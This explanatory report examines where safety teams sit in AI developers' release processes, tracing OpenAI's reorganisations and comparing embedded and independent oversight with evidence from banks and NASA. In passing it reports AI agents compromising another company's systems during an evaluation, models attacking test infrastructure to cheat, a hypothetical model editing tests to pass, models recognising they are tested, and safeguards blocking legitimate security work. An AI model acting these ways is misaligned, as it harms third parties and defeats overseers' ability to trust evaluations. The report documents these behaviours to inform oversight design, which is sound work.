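# Where safety teams sit in AI developers' release processes, and what gives them influence

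## What safety teams do between training and release

A safety team at an AI developer works mainly to find, measure or reduce the harm that the company's models could do. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), employ people to test each new model for dangerous abilities, attack its protections, build better ones and advise on whether and how to release it. Many technology companies also have a responsible AI team, an older and broader group that works on fairness, privacy, transparency and misuse in products. The two overlap, but a responsible AI team usually reviews a product, whereas a safety team examines the underlying model, often during training.

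Much of this work follows a frontier safety framework, the developer's public policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares three such policies. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards fall short. They also call for evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do), typically during training and both before and after deployment. The developer reports the results in a system card, a document published with the model that also describes its safeguards. A gate is a point in development that a model may pass only after a named review or approval.

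### The path of one model

This section follows GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, because OpenAI publicly explained several of its delays. Anthropic has published more about some of the steps, so the section uses its Claude models as examples for those.

Safety work starts with threat models, which describe who could do serious harm with a model and by what steps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, sorts the resulting risks into tiers. The top tier for cyber offence, for instance, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Staff decide before testing which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a tier, which makes the thresholds harder to argue away once the results arrive.

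A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. At this stage a model may already run code and use tools, so it can cause damage long before customers use it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment, and a new monitoring system for training runs. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators, and the system pages safety, security and research staff about the most serious alerts. If those staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert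 is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Developers save intermediate versions of a model during training, called snapshots or checkpoints, and safety staff test several of them. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which gives a better idea of what the model could do for someone who had defeated its protections. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company bases its final judgement on the release candidate (the version it proposes to release) and on the trend across earlier snapshots. Testing early also gives developers more time to respond to the results. On August 7, nearly four weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI said after internal evaluations that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the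 highest level in its Preparedness Framework. As Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before public release, usually comes next. Employees give the model access to code and internal systems, which makes this step risky in its own right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra had to pass new alignment evaluations, which OpenAI calls a gate, and then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

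Anthropic described a similar gate in more detail in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). It reported that it held the first usable version back from its internal coding tools for 24 hours. Specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, then combined the findings into a single recommendation. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and research leadership reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block. Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviour only later, during monitored internal use, and gave several reasons why the assessments had missed it. Its automated tests could not easily imitate very long working sessions, rare failures show up only in a large number of transcripts, and a small group of testers could not reproduce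 the variety of real use. The short window also led people to focus on the most blatant problems.

OpenAI had a similar experience with another model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A gate before internal use therefore seems worth having, but passing it is weak evidence of how a model will behave over days of real work. Both companies ended up relying on people who were watching their models after they had passed.

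The release candidate gets the heaviest testing. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that some of the test material was in the training data, so its staff built a second version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Experts also tried the model against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and built working attacks that used them. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded from these results that the model had reached the critical level, but that its strengthened safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

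Safety staff turn results into advice for the launch decision. OpenAI's framework requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. An internal Safety Advisory Group contributes recommendations. At Anthropic, subject experts document their findings and gather internal feedback, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then determines how the new model changes the company's overall assessment of catastrophic risk. Companies differ in who may stop a release.

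The decision usually covers who gets access and under what safeguards, as well as whether to release the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. It released a later model in two configurations with identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as open to general use, with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos as open only to vetted users. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched Astra in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations.

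Safety work continues after launch. OpenAI monitors Astra's external use for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, and runs a round-the-clock programme for responding to newly discovered ways around its safeguards. Six days after the launch, OpenAI also expanded the system card's account of what its alignment tests could not establish. On September 22 it revised a set of health-related scores after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluations.

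### The kinds of safety work

People at every step of this path do "safety", but their jobs have little in common day to day.

Capability evaluation estimates how much harm someone could do with a model if they tried. Methods range from automated question sets to uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. The results tend to understate what a model can do, because a tester who fails to get a dangerous answer may not have tried the right approach. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound.

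In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers look for ways to make a model misbehave despite its safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI used fixed sets of hostile prompts and automated attackers that adapt to the model's replies. When the adaptive attacker is allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all n. If attempts were independent, even a model that withstood 99% of single attacks would withstand 100 in a row only about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

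Safety teams build the safeguards that red-teamers attack. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (smaller programs that flag or block dangerous exchanges) and restricting who gets access. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a set of cyber tests designed to get around refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

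Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, and to detect when it does not. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where attacking the surrounding infrastructure was a tempting way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried it in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Such results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In about 29% of transcripts from their main behavioural tests, Anthropic's researchers found signs that Mythos Preview had privately considered whether it was being tested.

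Policy and documentation staff write the framework, check whether the company has followed it, and produce the system card and the reports that regulators require. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long.

It makes sense to divide this work among several teams. A biologist designing an uplift trial and an engineer running a classifier on live traffic need different skills and depend on different colleagues. Alignment researchers may spend a year on a method that no current launch needs, while evaluators work to a release date. It also helps to separate builders from testers, because the people who designed a safeguard are poorly placed to judge whether it works. Responsibility can spread widely. At OpenAI, for example, those who may propose changes to the company's framework include the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness,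 the Chief Information Security Officer and the General Counsel. The drawback is that each team may see only part of a worrying pattern while nobody is responsible for the whole. A central reviewer, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, is one way to combine what the teams find.

### Authority, influence and motivation

Discussions of safety teams often confuse formal authority, influence and motivation, which a company can supply separately. Formal authority is the right, under the company's rules, to approve, delay, restrict or stop a release. Influence is the difference a team makes to what the company trains, releases, restricts or delays, whether or not the team has formal authority. Motivation is the willingness of the team's members to keep doing the work well, including the parts that bring no visible credit.

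A safety team can have authority, influence or motivation without the other two. Suppose a developer has three safety teams. The biosecurity team has authority because the launch cannot proceed without its signature. But its test results always arrive a week after launch, so its members sign on the basis of the previous model's results and have stopped caring. The red team has no vote, and its two engineers are eager to return to their old jobs. It still changes the released model, because it attaches a working fix to every flaw it reports and the product engineers install the fixes the same afternoon. The alignment team is highly motivated and has worked through three weekends on a careful memo about deceptive behaviour. The memo has changed nothing, because nobody with a say in the launch has opened it and the team has no right to make them.

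Authority is the easiest of the three to see from outside, because companies write it down. Influence is harder to see, because it requires judging what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI says, for example, that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and a safety evaluation clearly contributed. But the evaluation result came within weeks of the cyber incident, which had already led OpenAI to pause training, so an outsider cannot tell how much delay the result alone would have caused. The Mythos Preview release is a somewhat clearer case. Anthropic restricted the release because of its cyber findings and noted that its framework had not required the restriction. The findings appear to have mattered more than the formal rule, although the published account does not show who argued for the decision.

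### The evidence and its limits

Company documents are the main source on release processes, but some of their claims are more reliable than others. Admissions that embarrass the company, such as Anthropic's account of what its 24-hour review missed, deserve considerable trust. A statement that a committee reviewed a launch deserves less, because it omits how often the company has gone against the committee's advice. Some wording is also too vague to check. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI rejected that reading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The documents also vary in detail. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones.

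Press reports and leaked memos can reveal disagreements that official documents omit. A memo is good evidence of what its author believed when writing it but a poor guide to what the company did next, and the leaker chose which memo to share. The value of a press report also depends on its source. The Axios report on Astra's delay relied on what OpenAI had told Axios, so it does not independently confirm OpenAI's account.

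Former employees know how decisions felt from the inside and may be freer to talk about them. But they are not a representative group, because dissatisfied employees are more likely to leave and to speak out, and their knowledge goes out of date. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, had publicly accused the company of rewriting its AI safety history. Such accounts are most credible when they describe a specific event that documents or other witnesses can confirm.

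Interview studies collect anonymous accounts from more people and can show which obstacles recur across companies. But they record what practitioners believe made a difference, which may not be what did. Studies of other industries, such as those on bank risk officers or engineering safety, can cover many more organisations and sometimes use measured outcomes like losses or accidents. However, their findings may not apply to AI developers. A bank's bad loans eventually appear in its accounts, whereas a harmful model may do damage that nobody traces back to the decision to release it.

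None of this is a controlled comparison of safety-team structures across frontier developers. Such a study would be hard to run because there are only a handful of these companies, none will assign its reporting lines at random, and the outcome of most interest, a catastrophe that did not happen, cannot be counted.

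## Where safety teams sit at the main developers

A team's reporting line is the chain of managers above it, who set its priorities, budget and promotions. OpenAI's reporting lines are the best documented, because reporters have followed its many reorganisations and the company has responded to some of their stories. In late 2026 its safety teams appear to sit inside the research organisation, under an executive responsible for both research and safety. Information about the other developers is older and less complete. Some of it describes who receives a safety finding, and that person may not manage the staff who made it.

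### Reporting lines in late 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese and gave her the new title of vice president of research and safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, which relays a Wired story. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. In August an OpenAI spokesperson said the leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI) all report to Jain, according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", which may mean her appointment had become permanent or may just be a looser title.

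According to a Substack commentary, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, Glaese reports to Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. This is plausible, since Chen announced the change to staff, but it rests on a single unverified source.

In October 2024 Anthropic appointed its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer, which made a senior research executive responsible for the overall safety assessment. The specialists who examined Claude Mythos Preview before internal use also sent their recommendation to research leadership. Press accounts from 2025 placed another group, the Frontier Red Team, in Anthropic's policy organisation. These facts suggest that Anthropic's safety staff do not all share one reporting line, but they do not show the full reporting structure.

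Google made a similar change before OpenAI did. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, to be closer to model development. Other responsibility teams moved to a central trust and safety group. That August, the leaders of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team described their team as part of a wider safety organisation under the researcher Anca Dragan. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) That safety organisation also handled safety training for current Gemini models, so long-term research and work on the next release had the same manager.

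Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. It has since reorganised its AI work around Meta Superintelligence Labs, so the 2023 move is weak evidence of who manages safety staff there now. Microsoft has a central Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company. In March 2023 it kept that office but laid off a separate ethics and society team, which left product designers with fewer people to help them turn the rules into design decisions.

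The table gives the most recent placement for each developer. Entries from 2023 and 2024 may be out of date, as any of these companies may have reorganised since. The reporting lines at xAI (which makes Grok) and at Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are unconfirmed.

| Team | Reports to | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety teams | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | July 2026 | TNW, relaying Wired |
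| OpenAI, leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks | Saachi Jain, head of safety | August 2026 | OpenAI's statement to TNW |
| Anthropic, specialists reviewing Mythos Preview | Research leadership received their recommendation; line managers unconfirmed | April 2026 | Anthropic's system card |
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment | Wider safety organisation under Anca Dragan | August 2024 | Post by the team's leaders |
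| Meta, former Responsible AI team | Mostly the generative AI product group; current line unconfirmed | November 2023 | Press reports |
| Microsoft, Office of Responsible AI | Unconfirmed | n/a | n/a |
| xAI, safety staff | Unconfirmed | n/a | n/a |

### OpenAI's reorganisations, 2023 to 2026

By the end of 2023 OpenAI had divided its safety work among three teams, roughly by how far off the danger was. Safety Systems worked on models already in use, such as those behind ChatGPT. Preparedness tested the most capable new models for catastrophic risks. Its first framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Superalignment studied how to control future systems far more capable than people, so its work had the least to do with any particular launch.

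OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covered Leike's resignation. OpenAI continued to do alignment research, which John Schulman, one of its cofounders, led for a few months before leaving for Anthropic in August. But the company had promised the computing power to a team that no longer existed, and the leaders best placed to insist on it had left.

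The number of people working on such problems also fell. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety remained by August 2024. This is one former employee's count. It covers the whole company and does not show how many left because of the reorganisation.

On 25 September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. A month later the company closed another team, AGI Readiness, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. AGI Readiness had advised on whether OpenAI and the wider world were prepared for much more capable AI. Its economic research went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage did not specify how OpenAI was redeploying the other staff. It was therefore unclear whether they would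 continue the team's advisory work in their new roles.

Mission Alignment lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February 2026 that the company had moved all seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". According to Platformer, OpenAI created the team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is a different job from Superalignment's work on how to control a superhuman system. TNW and Gizmodo are therefore misleading when they describe Mission Alignment as a successor to Superalignment, which seven people could not have replaced in any case. There is no sign that closing Mission Alignment removed any testing from the release process.

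A count of the safety teams that OpenAI has closed is less informative than an account of what each team did and who does that work now. In its August article, TNW calls Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI took apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. That count leaves out Mission Alignment, which TNW had included in its history of closures a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI was reported in March 2026 to have moved safety into its research organisation. A better-documented change followed in July, which TNW calls the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead. That count is consistent with the March reports. If those reports were right, safety was already part of research, and the July change mainly settled which research executive would run it.

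The July change coincided with the departure of Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024. His work had covered both model alignment and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework evaluations of potentially dangerous abilities, so the separation of 2023 had already weakened before Glaese took over. OpenAI needed a new head of safety systems and a new reporting line above that person, and reports differ on how the two roles fit together. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* says in its subheading that an executive over both research and safety would replace Heidecke's role, but the article names Jain as interim head. OpenAI's August statement also indicates that the separate safety role survived.

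Chen's reason for the change was that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions." Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. It is unclear whether safety staff now join decisions earlier, as OpenAI intended, because neither the company nor the press has published a comparison of launches before and after July.

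The TNW, Engadget and Gizmodo articles about July all relay Wired's reporting, so they add little independent evidence. Chen's explanation is the strongest corroboration because it comes from a senior executive who had authority over the change.

It is also hard to separate the effects of the new structure from those of losing experienced managers. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported in August that Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had all left. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams, left in July. If the next safety review had gone badly, the cause could have been the new reporting line or the departure of the person who knew how to run the review.

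### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The report drew particular attention because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face weeks earlier, and the team's job was to anticipate such events. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its stock market listing.

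OpenAI disputed the account on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, and named the three risk areas whose leaders report to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW published the denial. TNW acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its original article.

The two accounts agree that specialist leaders are responsible for separate kinds of risk, but disagree about whether those leaders and their staff still form a team. Neither side has published facts that would help to settle this, such as whether these leaders share a budget, whether anyone below Jain manages Preparedness as a whole, and whether they produce one assessment of a model or several.

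OpenAI's statement weakens the original TNW article's criticism that no single team now had a full view of the risks. If all three leads report to Jain, at least one manager should see all of their findings, although she also runs the rest of safety. The statement does not show that anyone below her looks for combinations of risks. Suppose the cyber lead finds that a model occasionally escapes its test environment, and the self-improvement lead finds that it can run long experiments unsupervised. Each result might fall below the threshold for its area, but somebody has to notice that a model that can do both may be more dangerous than either result implies.

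Dylan Scandinaro joined OpenAI from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness, and Engadget noted in July that OpenAI still had a Head of Preparedness. According to TNW, he has since moved to work on the implications of AI that can improve itself. This resembles one of the three areas in OpenAI's statement, so he may now lead only that area instead of all of Preparedness. That would fit the Financial Times' account of divided responsibility, and OpenAI could still say that Preparedness continues. The status of his old job is unclear, even though OpenAI's governance framework gives it a formal role.

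Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts", which goes further than the evidence allows. TNW reported that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Both articles relay the Financial Times, so the loss of a separate team is better supported than a loss of staff.

About a week after the reported change, OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber capabilities and decided to slow the model. This is good evidence that the company still evaluated catastrophic risks. But staff may have done much of the testing under the old arrangement, and OpenAI did not say who made the August decision, so the episode is only weak evidence about how well the new arrangement works.

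### Changes from October to December 2026

There is no clear report of another safety reorganisation at OpenAI in the autumn. No post dated 7 October to 9 November on the company's *Safety* news page has a title announcing one. This is only modest evidence that none happened, because the July change became public through a leaked account of a staff announcement.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a stricter process, in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The internal Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A company can add reviews like these without changing who reports to whom, so the reviewers may well have the same reporting lines as in August.

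OpenAI also split its stand-alone robotics team, which did not work on safety, between research under Chen and the applied organisation under Greg Brockman, the company's president. Ryan, in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, credits the original story to Fortune. The robotics change is some evidence that the safety reorganisations were part of a general preference for fewer separate teams, rather than a decision to single out safety. It is of little help in judging their consequences, because a safety team may need to stop its new manager from releasing something, and a robotics team usually does not.

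During the same period, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the three bodies they regarded as responsible for safety oversight: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. David Robinson, a Safety Transparency Lead, also left, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. None of these accounts describes a new reporting line.

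### The basic arrangements

These cases suggest five ways to place a safety team. Companies can combine them, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it put safety inside research and divided part of the work by risk.

A stand-alone team has its own leader and remit, and does not belong to a group that builds models or products. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team came close to this. Such a team is easy to identify, but it may depend heavily on one person. OpenAI closed AGI Readiness when Brundage resigned, Superalignment after both its leaders left, and Mission Alignment as Achiam took a new title. These changes in leadership may not have caused the closures, since a leader may leave because the company has already lost interest in the team. Still, a company that creates a stand-alone team would do well to choose its leader's successor in advance.

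A safety team inside research shares senior managers with the people who train the models. OpenAI's safety teams have been organised this way since at least July 2026, and Google DeepMind's safety organisation also sits within the division that builds Gemini. A safety team inside product reports to the people who turn models into services. Meta's 2023 reorganisation moved most of its responsible AI staff towards product. Both types of team are embedded, but research managers can change how a model learns, while product managers usually control the features, filters and access rules around it.

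A company can also divide the work by risk area, for example with one leader for cybersecurity and another for biology. A list of these leaders shows who is responsible for each subject, but not necessarily whom they report to. A biology lead may report to a head of safety, as OpenAI says its leads do, or to the manager of a research group.

In the last arrangement, a central team sets standards and manages its members, who are embedded in research or product groups. Microsoft has used a related model, in which "responsible AI champions" in business groups help colleagues apply the central office's rules. But a champion whose pay and promotion depend on the business group is less independent than an embedded member of the central team.

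Suppose a biologist discovers that a release candidate gives unusually good advice on a dangerous laboratory procedure. If she works in a stand-alone safety team, she tells her manager, who must persuade someone in research to retrain the model. If she works in research, a manager in her own reporting line can order the retraining, but may also have promised to finish the model within days. If she works in a product team, her colleagues can add a filter the same day but must ask research for any change to the model itself. If safety work is divided by risk area, the biology lead understands the problem immediately, but someone still has to compare it with the cyber lead's findings. If she belongs to a central safety team but is embedded with the engineers, she sits beside the people who would fix the problem, while her safety manager still decides on her promotion.

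Outside evaluators can work inside a developer without reporting to it. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, internal tools and systems. The agreement excludes some information, including model architectures. OpenAI ran a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. These evaluators' own organisations decide their pay and promotion, but the developer still controls much of what they can see and publish. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

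## Choosing between an embedded and an independent team

Unlike an embedded safety team, an independent one reports to managers who are not responsible for shipping the model. The main argument for embedding is that the team learns more and learns it earlier, while the main argument for independence is that the managers responsible for shipping don't control the careers of people who bring bad news. A company can give a team early access to information without giving those managers control over its members' careers, so the choice is less stark than it seemed in the dispute over OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation.

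### The case for embedding

Mark Chen gave two different reasons for putting OpenAI's safety teams under a research executive. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), his memo to staff said that faster model training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". In a separate statement to Wired, he promised safety "an earlier and more direct role". (TNW attributes those words to the memo too, but Engadget agrees with PYMNTS.) OpenAI could solve the coordination problem by making reviews delay fewer launches, but it would keep Chen's promise only if safety staff began to change more of what it trains and releases.

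A good argument for the statement is that early advice is much easier to follow. Suppose a model in training learns to pass coding exercises by editing the tests. A safety engineer who attends the weekly training meeting may notice that the scoring rewards this, and her colleagues can correct the scoring that afternoon. A reviewer who first sees the finished model may find the same behavior weeks later, when fixing it requires another round of training or a filter that catches only some cases.

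Embedded testers also know more about the model, such as which tools it was trained with, which test questions may have leaked into its training data and which checkpoint behaved strangely. This helps them draw out abilities that an outsider would miss. OpenAI acknowledged the value of such knowledge in November 2026, when it agreed to place four outside organisations inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported OpenAI's statement that assessors could get model checkpoints, source code and training data, and talk to researchers, depending on the evaluation. OpenAI expected this to help them find failures it had not anticipated. An embedded employee would have much of this access by default.

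Trust also affects which problems a safety team hears about. A researcher who sees a model do something odd can easily mention it to a safety colleague at the next desk, but telling a separate department might start a formal review that delays the researcher's own project. An independent team therefore probably hears mainly about problems that are too obvious to ignore, though nobody has published a count of the problems that researchers at AI developers report to each kind of team.

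Finally, members of a research group can propose a different way to build the model, while a reviewer at the end of the process can usually only object to the existing model. TNW's August article on Preparedness points out that warnings can be filed and forgotten in a central risk team, because the people writing the assessments are not those closest to the models. It adds that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason, although it names none.

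Much of the case for embedding is about access, which does not require a shared manager. A company could invite an independent team to every training meeting and let it read the code, but access by invitation is easier to lose. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research, one of the four outside groups, for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, and will choose which staff Apollo can interview. A separate department inside the company may have a milder version of this problem, such as not being told that a meeting has moved to another day. Embedding makes access more dependable, but a company determined to share information could get most of the benefit without it.

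### The case for independence

Managers who must ship a model can weaken its safety testing without ordering anyone to hide a result. For example, a research director may have promised a model by the end of the month and also manage the tester most likely to delay it. She can ask him to spend the week on a different experiment, decide that repeating a borderline test is a poor use of scarce computing power, or at the end of the year promote a colleague who seemed more pragmatic. Each decision is easy to defend, and none will appear in a system card. The tester notices who gets promoted, and he may begin to describe borderline results more gently.

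Working closely with a development team can make a tester more lenient, even if her pay is safe. Someone who has spent two months helping to build a safeguard wants it to work. She has probably also adopted the team's assumptions about which attacks are realistic, and she likes the people a delay would hurt. US law addresses this problem in accounting by requiring the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down from that client after five years.

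Separate reporting lines also make disagreements more visible. If safety and research share a manager, that manager can settle a dispute privately, and the chief executive hears a single recommendation. Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety work at OpenAI, could do this. She may settle such disputes well, and more quickly than a committee would. But if she settles one badly, the people above her may never learn there was a dispute.

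Chen's managers are responsible for meeting the release schedule, which is a stronger objection to the July change than the one in aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. aidatumpoint argues that the change moved safety further from the decisions that set the pace of releases, but Chen's organisation trains the models, so his managers are probably closer to the schedule than a separate department would be.

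### Evidence from banks

Banks have a similar problem, because traders and executives can earn large bonuses from risks that later ruin the bank. The chief risk officer, who is supposed to measure and limit those risks, reports to the chief executive at some banks and to the board of directors at others. Economists could compare how the two groups of banks fared in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

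*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared how banks were governed in 2006, before the crisis, with their share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) from July 2007 to December 2008, starting from a sample of 372 banks publicly traded in the United States. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did significantly better than the others on both measures, while banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive performed significantly worse.

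Aebi and colleagues found no significant relation between performance and most of the other risk management features they tested, such as whether the risk officer sat on the executive board or whether the bank had a dedicated risk committee. This suggests that a senior title or a new committee may achieve little if the officer still answers to the person whose plans she has to question. However, the comparison of reporting lines probably rests on far fewer than 372 banks. Most banks had no chief risk officer before the crisis, and only 49 in the sample reported having one on the executive board.

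Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 of the 100 largest US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. Their main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days).

Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had lower tail risk during it, fewer bad loans and better returns. The link between the index and tail risk also held from 1995 to 2010. But the index combines several signs of a risk officer's importance, so the result is better evidence for strong risk management in general than for any particular reporting line.

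Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between their risk management index and share returns in normal years. Investors seemed to value strong risk management only in a crisis. If investors treat AI developers the same way, an independent safety team will look like a pure cost in years when nothing goes wrong, and its budget will be hardest to defend then.

Neither study assigned reporting lines at random, so selection effects could bias the results. A cautious board might ask the risk officer to report to it and also avoid dangerous loans. The bank would then do well in a crisis because of the board's caution, even if the reporting line had no effect. Conversely, a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a powerful risk department to manage them, which would make strong risk management look less useful than it is.

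Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with less capital and larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk management, as one would expect if risky banks prepare for trouble. But the banks that had suffered the highest tail risk in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than the others for the next decade, even though banks in general strengthened their controls. This fits the idea that some banks have a riskier culture. It is also discouraging for any AI developer that expects to fix its safety structure after the first serious incident.

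The two economists reduced the problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. This method cannot rule out that a bank became more cautious and strengthened its risk department in the same year. After further tests, they concluded that such changes could not explain the whole association, but they conceded that the two explanations are very hard to separate. The bank evidence therefore moderately supports independence.

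### Evidence from NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed the loss of the shuttle on NASA's organisation as well as on the foam that struck its wing. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for resources and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. They could approve the programme's reasoning or argue against it in meetings with people who nearly always knew more. They therefore lacked both the independence that a separate team is meant to have and the technical knowledge expected of an embedded one.

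The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, approve every exception to them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board had also looked at organisations with strong safety records, including the US Navy's nuclear reactor and submarine safety programmes, which kept technical authority separate from the people running projects.

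NASA had received similar advice before. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission told it to set up an independent safety office. NASA created a formally independent office at headquarters, but that office did not control the safety staff at the field centres, who still depended on the programmes they checked.

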